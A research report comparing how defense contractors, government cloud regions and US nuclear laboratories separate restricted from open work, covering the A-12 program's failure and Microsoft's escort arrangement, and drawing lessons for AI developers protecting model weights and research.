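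A facility's senior manager must remain fully informed of its classified operations, according to the firm Adamo Security, but access to a special access program still depends on need-to-know. Other executives may have no access. They might learn how many people the program employs and what it costs, but they have to trust a colleague's account of whether it is working.

### A team, a division or a subsidiary

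The simplest arrangement is a cleared team inside an existing business unit. This suits a radar company, for example, if the classified radar is similar to those it already sells, because the same engineers can work on both. They can also return to unclassified work when the contract ends.

A separate division makes more sense for a company with a steady flow of secret work that needs its own managers, workshops and security staff. Lockheed's Skunk Works and Boeing's Phantom Works are well-known examples. Some special access programs require a new decision every time a person joins, while others accept the person's existing approval from another program of the same sensitivity, which makes it easier for a division to move engineers between projects.

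A legally separate subsidiary is useful when the parent company is the security concern. If a Swedish company bought the radar maker, the American business could lose its clearance unless the new owner accepted limits on its control. The clearance rule deals with foreign ownership in section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Two common arrangements are:

- Special security agreement: the Swedish owner keeps a representative on the subsidiary's board, but directors who are cleared US citizens with no ties to the owner outnumber its representatives. The subsidiary may need a further government decision before it can see the most sensitive information, including special access programs.
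- Proxy agreement: the owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens approved by the government. They run the subsidiary independently, while the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

Under both arrangements, a committee of cleared directors oversees security, and the company controls visits and electronic communications between the subsidiary and its parent. A small foreign stake with no right to a board seat usually requires much less, often only a board resolution.

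### The A-12 and the warnings that failed

The A-12 was a stealth aircraft meant to replace the Navy's A-6 Intruder, which attacked targets from aircraft carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. It was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The first flight was due in June 1990, but the aircraft never flew. The Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991, after spending just over $3 billion on the program, as GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991) reported. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

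On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would finish development within the price ceiling, although three earlier warnings had suggested otherwise.

| Date | Who raised the problem | Projected cost above the ceiling | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst, in a footnote | About $200 million | The program manager continued to describe the A-12 as on track |
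| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's office | $500 million, with a one-year delay | The office withdrew its draft after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed |
| March 1990 | Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost official | At least $1 billion | Officials mentioned it to Cheney as a risk, without emphasis |
| June 1990 | The contractors | More than they could absorb | The Navy secretary ordered an inquiry |

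Secrecy probably delayed the third warning. The contractors' monthly cost reports showed clear signs of trouble, and the Navy forwarded them to Cheney's department every quarter. But the department kept them under special access procedures, and Christle, its deputy director for cost management, could not read them until late March 1990. He found the overrun within a day or two. John Betti, the acquisition chief, later said he had seen Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, though Christle was new to it at least partly because he had not had access.

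The Department of Defense Inspector General also described a January 1990 visit by Pentagon cost reviewers to General Dynamics. Security rules required the reviewers to hand their notes to the company before leaving. One set disappeared, and General Dynamics later concluded that the notes had contained nothing classified. The procedure seemed to follow the rules, but the Inspector General questioned any rule that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

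Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among the causes of the failure, and says that secrecy kept away officials who worked for Cheney and for the Navy secretary, Lawrence Garrett. But the first two warnings came from people who knew enough to see the problem. Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed how serious the trouble was if officials had used them properly. He criticised the contractors for not reporting the expected overrun, and the program manager and two admirals for poor judgment or oversight. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that one admiral had to retire and that Garrett reassigned and censured the other two officers.

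Betti had access to Christle's figures but accepted general assurances from the Navy and the contractors. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had deliberately suppressed the figures, but faulted Betti for not making the Navy or the contractors show where the figures were wrong. Betti resigned in December 1990.

The aircraft was also too heavy, and FAS describes problems with its radar and delays to its advanced electronics. The contractors ran into serious technical difficulties during a design review in August 1989. The Navy accepted that review in December even though the contractors' work was incomplete, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992). On May 31, 1990, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy they would miss the first flight date, exceed the price ceiling and fail to meet some specifications.

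The contract made the two companies liable for costs above the ceiling, so bad news about the program could mean losses for them. They had agreed to share profits and losses roughly equally, but for the quarter ending in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 to its shareholders, while McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas was counting on future savings and on claims against the government that it had not yet submitted. The Inspector General considered its assumptions unjustified.

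Government auditors and contracting officers also failed to compare the contractors' bills with their physical progress. An audit then found the government had overpaid by $227 million, which it recovered from later payments. By December 1990 the Navy's program office expected the contractors' development work to cost $7.5 billion, 57 percent above the ceiling.

Secrecy therefore kept some capable reviewers away, but it doesn't explain why officials dismissed the warnings they received. It also didn't make the aircraft overweight, unless it kept the designers from information they needed.

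### Did secrecy keep stealth knowledge from the designers?

McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics claimed that the government had withheld its "superior knowledge" of how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft, and that this excused their failure. Other companies had already built two such aircraft for the Air Force, the F-117A and the B-2 bomber. The Inspector General reported the claim without deciding whether it was true.

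In 1995 testimony quoted in an online forum discussion, *A-12 Avenger Scenario(s)*, former Navy secretary John Lehman recalled an "unquestioned assumption" at the start that the Navy would have full access to B-2 technology. His testimony is evidence of what the Navy expected, but it doesn't show that the missing information would have solved the A-12's problems. The forum poster also argues that a book on the A-12 took the remark out of context.

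The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2011. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the earlier stealth programs were among the government's most closely guarded secrets, so it was difficult to establish what the government had known. The justices ruled 9–0 that when a case would reveal state secrets, courts may not try the claims or award relief to either side, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. The court reasoned that both sides must have accepted this risk. It did not decide whether better access would have saved the A-12.

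The current special access manual has a procedure for transferring technology between programs. If both programs have the same category and classification level, their government managers can approve the transfer. Otherwise, a more senior office decides. The procedure only helps if someone knows that another program has something useful, and secrecy makes that less likely.

### The F-117

Lockheed developed the F-117 under similar secrecy, yet it is widely considered a success. William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, insisted that the F-117 and the stealth bomber met the test for the strictest classification, according to War on the Rocks. The F-117 first flew in 1981, and the government didn't acknowledge it publicly until 1988. F-117s bombed Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War air campaign, ten days after the Navy cancelled the A-12.

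Lockheed flew two small demonstration aircraft before it built the F-117, so it had early evidence that the basic design worked. The A-12 team had not flown a prototype when it agreed to a price ceiling for an aircraft that also had to operate from carriers. Two programs are too few to measure the effect of secrecy, but the F-117 shows that a company can develop a difficult new product under special access rules.

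### What an AI developer can copy

An AI developer could use much of this procedure without a classified contract. For each restricted project, the company could keep a list of people with access and require someone on the project to justify every addition. It could count IT administrators as part of the project and hold a final briefing with anyone who leaves.

The company structure is harder to copy. A defense program usually has one government customer and a bounded product, such as a radar or an aircraft. The contractor can build its other products without the program's results. But an AI developer's core research goes into every product it sells. If Ruth's team finds a cheaper way to train models, the company will want to use it for its next chatbot, its coding tool and the model it supplies to government customers.

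A defense contractor can use special access information in its own research only with specific written permission from the government contracting office and the program's government manager. The government may then inspect that research like any other part of the program. When the contract ends, the contractor can keep the information only if the contracting office agrees in writing. If an AI developer treated all its core research as special access information, it would need permission each time it moved a useful method into a product, which would make these transfers very slow.

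Government contracts fit the defense model much better because each has a customer and a defined purpose. If a cleared team only uses finished models, placing it in an existing business unit is probably enough. A developer with many classified contracts might prefer a separate division. It would have little reason to create a subsidiary with an independent board unless a foreign owner gained substantial control of the company.

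A few small compartments protect core research better than a large secret division does, although product engineers will sometimes need restricted details to fix a fault.

The A-12 case suggests that a developer should also give some independent reviewers access from the beginning. Suppose a secret training run has used 70 percent of its computing budget but is only halfway to its goal. A chief executive who hears only from the project's manager may not find out until the budget is used up. A finance analyst with access could compare the budget with the results and report directly to the chief executive. A safety reviewer would need to see the raw test results, and both reviewers should be able to keep their own notes.

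The usual need-to-know principle could exclude these reviewers. In an earlier version of its rules, the Department of Defense (2013) limited access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary for execution of the program". A training run can continue without an independent analyst, so a manager who applied that principle strictly could refuse to admit one. The developer's own rules should list independent review as a reason for access. Each reviewer slightly raises the risk of a leak, so the developer should name two or three people for each project instead of admitting the whole finance or safety department.

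## How cloud providers staff US-person-only regions

Cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, restrict who may operate the systems they run for the US government. Unlike a defense contractor, which puts the designers of a secret radar inside the program, they leave many of the engineers who wrote the software in the general workforce. This separation causes difficulty when something breaks and the operators don't know how to fix it.

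### What a government region separates

A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. A government region keeps four things apart from the provider's ordinary regions:

- Location: the machines are in the United States.
- Network: the region is isolated from the others and has its own connection points, which normally use encryption that meets a federal standard.
- Accounts: customers need an account for that region, and the provider limits who can get one.
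- Operators: only staff who pass a legal or security test may run the machines and the software on them.

US-person-only regions hold sensitive but unclassified data. For the Defense Department, this includes material that directly supports military operations. The department's cloud rules let only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents handle such data, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Providers must also show FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services, that these staff have passed background checks.

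Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a stricter rule for its government regions, called GovCloud. It promises that only US citizens administer them, "logically and physically", so the rule covers remote administrators as well as technicians who replace disks. Customer terms published by Mission Cloud, a reseller, apply the same limit to contractors. On its page about military export rules, however, AWS refers to "US Persons", which it defines as citizens and green-card holders. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear which one applies to a green-card holder who wants a job running GovCloud. The definition also omits refugees and asylees, whom the export rules include.

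An AI developer shouldn't copy the citizens-only rule unless a law or government contract requires it.

Microsoft divides the staff of its government cloud, Azure Government, into people who have passed background checks and people who have not, according to a security plan that ProPublica obtained. Unscreened staff could still work on the system if a screened operator escorted them. When ProPublica asked whether they also used escorts, Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle didn't reply.

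### From alarm to repair

Suppose a storage service in a government region starts failing at 2 a.m. The table shows how a provider could repair it without giving staff on the general side access to the region.

| Step | Who does it | What crosses between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds, and someone finds the failing service | Screened operator | Nothing |
| The operator follows written instructions, such as restarting the service | Screened operator | Nothing |
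| The instructions don't work, so the operator asks the team that wrote the software | Both sides | A description of the fault, perhaps with logs stripped of customer data |
| The team reproduces the fault in an ordinary region and writes a fix | Global engineers | Nothing |
| Colleagues review the fix and run tests on it | Global engineers | Nothing |
| The operator installs the fix on a few machines, then on the rest | Screened operator | The tested fix |

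The hardest faults to fix appear only in the government region, perhaps because its encryption or hardware differs. The engineers can't reproduce them elsewhere, so they need to see the live system or tell the operator what to type. An escort lets them do this, but their commands may then reach the live system without the usual review and tests.

*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) proposed including network layouts, performance figures and access logs in the information that barred foreigners could not receive from Pentagon cloud systems. Describing a fault can reveal such information, so the operator would need to know who will read a request for help before sending it.

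### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had relied for nearly a decade on "digital escorts" in the United States to let engineers in China help maintain Defense Department systems. An engineer filed an online ticket to take on a repair, and an escort picked it up and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system.

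Many escorts worked for staffing companies. One, Insight Global, advertised the job in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, while technical skills were only "nice to have". An escort there said the team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China, and that escorts couldn't tell whether the engineers' commands were malicious.

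Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort wouldn't notice if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. But he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escorts were mainly there to stop them from seeing passwords and customer data. That takes much less skill than judging a command, which requires knowing roughly what the engineer knows.

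Microsoft chose escorts partly because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who presented its plans to the government, said Pentagon officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the system directly. He said hiring them would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. At the advertised starting wage, 50 full-time escorts would earn about $1.9 million a year in total, far less than 50 experienced cloud engineers would.

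Some people involved objected early on. A former Microsoft employee who worked on security strategy considered the idea too risky. A project manager who helped hire the first escorts through the defense company Lockheed Martin doubted that the low pay would attract people with the right skills. Under federal guidelines for on-site maintenance, escorts were already supposed to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

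### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had followed government requirements, that its global staff had no direct access to customer systems, and that it trained escorts to protect data and use the necessary commands. It also used automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said these and other controls, including logs of system activity, left minimal risk.

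Such controls could catch an attack that an escort missed, but perhaps too late. The Insight Global escort was sure that someone would discover a malicious update, but did not know whether they would do so before the update did damage.

Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement. The 125-page plan obtained by ProPublica, dated February 28, 2025, has several paragraphs on "Escorted Access" about two-thirds of the way through. But Microsoft didn't mention that unscreened staff could be foreigners working abroad, or that escorts could be contractors. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's IT, accepted the plan. Kratos, an outside assessor that Microsoft paid to carry out the annual assessments, said it checked whether companies documented their controls accurately. It didn't say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan.

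DISA's press office had trouble finding anyone who knew about the escorts, and one spokesperson told ProPublica that he had asked more than three dozen people. But Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general closed the case that August and passed his information to management.

### The Pentagon's response

On July 18, three days after the article appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department cloud systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the department's technology suppliers the same day. His memo (Department of Defense, 2025) extended the review to cloud providers' personnel security and insider-threat programmes.

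In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme, and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. ProPublica reported that he conceded Microsoft had designed the programme to comply with contracting rules, but called the risk unacceptable. The letter was milder than a "cure notice", which could have led the department to end contracts.

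Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems. According to ProPublica, the rules issued in September barred only staff from "adversarial" countries and allowed other foreigners to work under escort. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers also had to log the identities of the escort and engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and every command.

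In December 2025 Congress turned the ban into law. The reports differ on whom it covers:

- ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* describes a ban on people based in China and other adversarial countries.
- GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even under the supervision of an American.

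A Chinese citizen who has a green card and works in Seattle could work on the Pentagon's cloud under its residency rule. A ban on people based in China would also allow this, but a ban on Chinese citizens would not. A provider should check the statute itself before moving her off the job.

In March 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026) announced a further inquiry, required by Congress, into access from countries of concern. (The Department of War is the Defense Department's newer name.) The Pentagon told ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether Hegseth's investigation had found anything. As of December 2026, no findings from that investigation or either audit were publicly known. The case therefore shows a serious weakness, but not that anyone exploited it.

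ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to support cloud systems at the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce, as well as the Pentagon.

### When the experts stay outside

A cleared American typed the commands, as the Pentagon's admission rule required. But the rule did little to prevent sabotage, because the people who understood the commands were on the general side. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if it filled its restricted side with people who met the formal requirements but depended on excluded colleagues to understand the work.

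Requiring qualified escorts is a sensible correction, but it brings back much of the cost that Microsoft wanted to avoid. Someone who can judge any command sent to a storage service could probably do many of the repairs herself, and would expect more than $18 an hour. Keeping one such person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A provider with 20 specialised services would need 100 people, unless some could cover several services.

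Crowley had a reasonable counterargument. He recalled asking a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in another supplier's product, and the official couldn't say. Foreign engineers write software that the government uses, and a citizens-only operations team doesn't change that. However, a provider can review and test a software update for weeks before installing it, while an escort on a live call may have a few seconds to look at a command.

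### Missing and late AI services

Besides its staffing demands, a restricted region may get services later than standard regions do, or not at all. AWS published a blog post on how GovCloud customers can use Bedrock, its service for running models, to reach AI models in its standard regions. Customers would have little need for this if GovCloud already offered every model they wanted. The drawback is that a question sent to a standard region presumably leaves the area that only US citizens administer.

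Products can also need a separate release. *Microsoft Deploys Codename MDASH AI Scanning for Government* (Edwards, 2026) reported on September 9, 2026, that Microsoft had brought an AI cybersecurity tool to Azure Government. A buyer could measure the delay by comparing that date with the tool's commercial release.

The choice of AI models can be limited on the Pentagon's classified networks, which are separate from these regions. Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model the department could use there. In March of that year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven other technology companies, according to *Pentagon strikes AI deals with 7 tech giants* (Geo News, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that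 the fast-tracked move off Anthropic was nearly complete.

The change took about five months from the announcement of the new agreements. A contract dispute caused it, so the timeline doesn't show how much delay US-person staffing causes. But the timeline suggests that an organisation with only one approved model may need a long time to replace it.

Delays matter more when models improve quickly. If a developer releases a better model every six months and each one reaches the government region four months late, government customers have the newest model for only two months in every six. To tell whether the government region is falling behind, the developer should record each model's release date and the price of the same task in both regions, along with any features the government region lacks.

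### Serving models and guarding weights

An AI developer could use a similar region to run finished models. Staff on the general side would write the serving software, which loads a model and answers customers' questions. Restricted staff would check each new version, install it and keep the machines running. The weights would enter the region in encrypted form, and only the answers would normally leave.

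The developer could also build a second region with the same hardware and software but an older, less sensitive model. Engineers on the general side could then reproduce most faults without seeing the new weights or any customer data. The developer would have to pay for idle machines, but fewer repairs would need an escort.

Hardware can limit what even the restricted operators can reach. AWS describes servers that block all administrative access, including by Amazon employees. An operator could restart such a server after a failure without being able to read the weights in its memory. AWS's claim that this eliminates the possibility of human error and tampering is too strong, because whoever writes the serving software could still hide an instruction to copy the weights. Someone on the restricted side must therefore be able to understand that code.

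Staffing could still be difficult. At the invented company, 12 people move weights, and a US-person rule might leave six. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each. Six could manage if the company moved weights only during office hours and designed its night-time repairs so that nobody needed to handle the weights.

A US-person-only region protects only the copies of the model weights stored inside it. If the training team keeps the same weights on a less secure system, a thief can take them from there.

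Research is much harder to organise this way. An operator repairing a service knows what result to aim for, and many repairs follow written instructions. A researcher changes her code several times a day and uses each result to decide what to try next. If she made 20 changes a day and a qualified reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take five hours a day, so eight researchers would need five full-time reviewers.

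A cloud engineer can fix a storage fault without learning anything about the customer's files. But if an uncleared researcher at an AI developer asks a cleared colleague to run an experiment on a new model, the researcher needs to know the results, which may reveal the method the cleared team is trying to keep secret.

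## How national laboratories run open and classified research on one site

Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, have long done open and classified work at the same institution, often in the same field. Cloud providers mostly avoid this arrangement. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees all three laboratories.

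### Areas, badges and networks

A weapons laboratory has roughly three kinds of space:

- Open areas, where people without clearances can work and outside partners can visit.
- Limited areas, which are fenced or guarded spaces for classified work. Staff need a clearance to enter without an escort.
- Higher-security areas, such as rooms for intelligence work or special access programs, which have their own access lists.

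Each badge shows its holder's clearance. The Energy Department grants two clearances of its own, L and Q, and Q covers the more sensitive nuclear weapons information. As at a defense contractor, the badge gets a researcher through the gate, but she must also have a need-to-know for each project.

Classified computers run on separate networks. Los Alamos keeps its supercomputers off the wider internet, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The lab stores some nuclear data on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches, because the data is too sensitive to keep on an accessible network.

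Some foreign visitors need a background review even if they will see nothing classified. *10 U.S.C. § 6222* requires the government to complete one before it admits a citizen of any country on the Energy Department's sensitive countries list to the non-public parts of an NNSA facility. The review draws on what the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence know about the person, including any evidence of espionage. Congress wants each review finished within 15 days but does not require it.

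Documents need approval before public release. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives material it has approved for the public a number beginning "LA-UR", in which "UR" stands for "unlimited release". Even its press release announcing that an OpenAI model was running on one of its supercomputers carried such a number (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

### A day on both sides

Elena, a hypothetical materials scientist at Livermore, studies 3D-printed metal parts with outside partners in the morning. In the afternoon she works on how the metal in a nuclear weapon ages.

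| | Open project | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A building outside the guarded area | A room in a limited area |
| Colleagues | A German postdoc and an engineer from a car company | Cleared staff with a need-to-know |
| Phone | On her desk | In a locker outside the room |
| Computer | A laptop with internet access | A terminal on a classified network |
| Notes | She can take them home | They stay in approved storage |
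| Results | A journal article, after review | A report that few people may read |

A scientist who does both classified and open research still knows the classified results when she returns to open work. Suppose she learns on the classified side that a certain alloy cracks after ten years, and an uncleared postdoc then suggests using it. If she explains the problem, she may reveal a classified result, but if she says nothing, he may waste a month. Reviewers have to check her articles for disclosures like this too, because an unexplained choice of alloy could reveal what she learned.

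Elena's clearance also affects her life outside work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025), which applies the Energy Department's rules, requires clearance holders to take random drug tests and report all foreign travel, including holidays, on top of the continuing checks that come with any clearance. They must also report certain concerns about other people who hold or are seeking a clearance. These conditions apply all week, even to a researcher who spends only one afternoon a week on classified work.

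### Berkeley's cleared staff

Berkeley Lab, which also belongs to the Energy Department, has no classified space, and nobody may create, read or store classified information there. A few staff hold clearances because their jobs involve national security projects or classified discussions with the department, but they must do their classified work elsewhere.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory keeps its cleared workforce small. A manager must document why each person needs a clearance, and the laboratory's deputy director approves every request. Like a defense contractor, the laboratory can't hold cleared employees in reserve, and a manager can't request a clearance just to test whether someone is fit for a job. If someone won't need access for 90 days or more, the laboratory may end the clearance.

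An AI developer with a few government advisers could copy this cheaply. The advisers could work in an ordinary office and travel to a customer's secure room when necessary, so the company would not need its own. This arrangement wouldn't suit the people who train a restricted model, since they need access to the model every day.

### Why the laboratories keep open research

Classified work has come to depend on unclassified science, according to the Commission on Science and Security, which reviewed the Energy Department's laboratories in 2002. A weapons laboratory that closed its open research would still need new materials and better computing methods, but it would have to get them from outsiders, and fewer of its own staff would be able to discuss the work with those outsiders.

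Open projects also help with recruiting. A student can spend a summer at the laboratory without a clearance and decide whether she likes it. If she takes a job there, she can do useful work on open projects while the government investigates her for a clearance. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes, whereas a classified result may have only a handful of qualified readers.

Livermore has gone furthest in giving open research a place of its own. Its site was once so secure that outsiders found it slow and difficult to use the laboratory's resources, according to Hacienda's *Livermore Open Campus Gives Competitive Edge to Tri-Valley Industry*. In 2011 Livermore and Sandia, which has a site next door, opened the first phase of a shared 110-acre campus with lighter security. Visitors can work there beside laboratory staff for a few hours to several months (Sandia National Laboratories'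 *Livermore Valley Open Campus (LVOC)*). Research there covers fields including bioscience, cyber security and hydrogen.

The founders of the Livermore Valley Open Campus wanted closer ties with private companies because they thought the laboratories needed those ties to understand new threats and deploy solutions. Flad Architects' *Livermore Valley Open Campus* describes a plan to expand the campus over 30 years to about 3 million square feet and up to 4,000 people.

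Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Destination for Excellence* (2026) claims more than a decade of success in connecting the laboratories with industry and universities. This is the laboratory's own assessment, and better evidence would be the number of visitors who later took jobs there or of open projects that helped a classified one. The campus does show that a weapons laboratory can run an open research area next to its secure one for years.

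An AI developer would get fewer of these benefits from its general side. New hires could work there while waiting for admission to the restricted side, as they can at Livermore. But the general side has commercial secrets too, so outsiders can't criticise most of its work. A developer that wants outside criticism has to publish some of that work, or bring in university researchers for projects it is willing to discuss openly.

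### The crackdown after the Wen Ho Lee case

In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that the Energy Department's security and counterintelligence were completely inadequate, and that this had made it possible for China to obtain classified information (Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*). The best-known person officials suspected of passing nuclear secrets to China was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American physicist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and they dropped the other 58 counts.

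Los Alamos had another serious failure in May 2000, when two hard drives containing classified weapons information went missing. They turned up more than a month later in a classified area that investigators had already searched twice. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary who chaired the commission, describes both cases in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He agreed that the laboratories had real weaknesses and wrote that the department had paid too little attention to computer security, even though a spy could now download files instead of photographing drawings page by page.

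The department responded with new rules for all its laboratories, including those that did little or no classified work. The American Physical Society said many of these rules deeply affected unclassified research. By the time the commission reported, the disputed policies included polygraph tests, advance screening of foreign visitors, a "zero-tolerance" approach to security violations, and labels for sensitive but unclassified information.

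Hamre thought many of the measures were misguided or misapplied. He reported that they contributed to a decline in morale, especially at the three weapons laboratories, where the crackdown was harshest. Security officers came to believe that scientists couldn't be trusted without detailed rules, and scientists thought the officers cared more about proving compliance than protecting secrets. In July, UPI (2002) reported the commission's warning that the emphasis on security was endangering scientific creativity.

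The complaints are hard to dismiss because the commission's 19 members included a former CIA director and a former defense secretary, as the American Institute of Physics noted at the time. Still, their evidence is mostly about morale and trust. Hamre doesn't count the applicants and postdocs who stayed away, or the Asian American staff who left. He does report that foreign students rose from 16 to 19 percent of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. Most of that period came before the new rules, so the rise is weak evidence of the rules' effect.

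The commission did not want to abandon security. Hamre compared the sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and argued that a department that tried to guard the whole ocean would guard the islands badly. The Commission on Science and Security made 45 recommendations, including these:

- Foreign visitors: keep collecting information about them, but let laboratory directors use judgment about screening visitors in advance for unclassified work.
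- Polygraphs: use them mainly to investigate a suspicion, and only sparingly to screen staff.
- Sensitive unclassified information: stop using this label, and consider moving material that needs protection into one clear category.
- Violations: leave room for judgment instead of treating every mistake alike.
- Responsibility: make each laboratory's director answerable for both its science and its security.

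Arithmetic supports the advice on polygraphs. Suppose a laboratory tests 5,000 people, five of whom are spies. If the test catches four of the five but wrongly flags one honest person in 20, it will also flag about 250 innocent people. Investigators then have about 254 suspects and no quick way to find the four spies among them. The test is more useful when other evidence has already reduced the suspects to a few people. An AI developer that screens all its staff with a monitoring system will have the same problem with false alarms.

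A developer can follow the recommendation on responsibility and still keep research managers out of vetting decisions. Someone independent can decide whether Elena may join a project, while the head of research is responsible if the project leaks or the security rules halt it.

According to AIP, the department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations. Those 39 could range from reforms that had only reached a first meeting to reforms that were finished, so the figure is weak evidence of what changed.

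### Current limits on foreign citizens

Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred the weapons laboratories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to non-public areas that directly support NNSA's work. The rule also covers nuclear weapons factories and some sites that support naval reactors. Congress re-enacted it in December 2025 when it reorganised the law.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the rule for one person at a time. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary must certify to Congress that:

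1. admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States;
2. the person will not see classified or restricted data;
3. the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
4. the background review found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

To keep ten Chinese postdocs in a covered building, a laboratory would need ten certifications from a cabinet secretary. The commission had proposed asking laboratory directors to use their judgment, which would be much easier.

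Under the US Code, the department may admit US citizens and permanent residents, so a Chinese physicist with a green card can work in a covered building if the laboratory agrees. But the exemption doesn't mention refugees or asylees. An Iranian engineer with asylum in the United States counts as a US person under the export rules, yet she appears to need a waiver to enter the same building until she gets a green card.

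Foreign scientists' access depends largely on where a laboratory draws the boundary between open and restricted areas. In *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, Ambrose (2024) cites a statement from Congress that a laboratory may partition facilities that serve both weapons work and basic research, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which does fusion experiments. A Chinese astrophysicist might therefore be able to enter one part of the facility but not another. The boundary could also be in question at the open campus, because NNSA helped found it, even though the work there is unclassified.

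Some senators wanted a much wider ban. Ambrose reports that Congress did not adopt Marco Rubio's 2024 proposal to cover all the department's national laboratories. The U.S. Senate's *GATE Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a similar ban and added Cuba. It would have affected places such as Berkeley, which have no classified information on site. Congress reenacted the existing rule in December 2025, still limited to the four countries and NNSA's facilities.

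### AI developers' models at the weapons laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share (OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). That May, OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox. By late August, Venado was running the model on a classified network for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

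The arrangement also divides OpenAI's staff. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review the laboratories' planned uses of its models and advise on safety. Most of the engineers who built o3 presumably have no clearance, so a cleared colleague would have to describe any fault to them without showing them the data, as in a government cloud region.

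Livermore had meanwhile chosen another supplier for some of its work, and in July 2025 it made Anthropic's Claude available to the entire laboratory for research in fields from climate science to nuclear deterrence (Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*). During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products, in directives of February 27 and March 3, 2026. On their face, the directives covered the Energy Department, which owns Livermore. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

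Moving Venado to the classified network made it available for weapons research but cut off several open projects that used it. In its first year, Venado had helped with research on disease treatment and the power grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory said it had always planned the move and promised another AI machine for basic science in 2026. But in July 2026, about 11 months after o3 began running on the classified network, NNSA (2026) was still presenting plans for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Vox reported that one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

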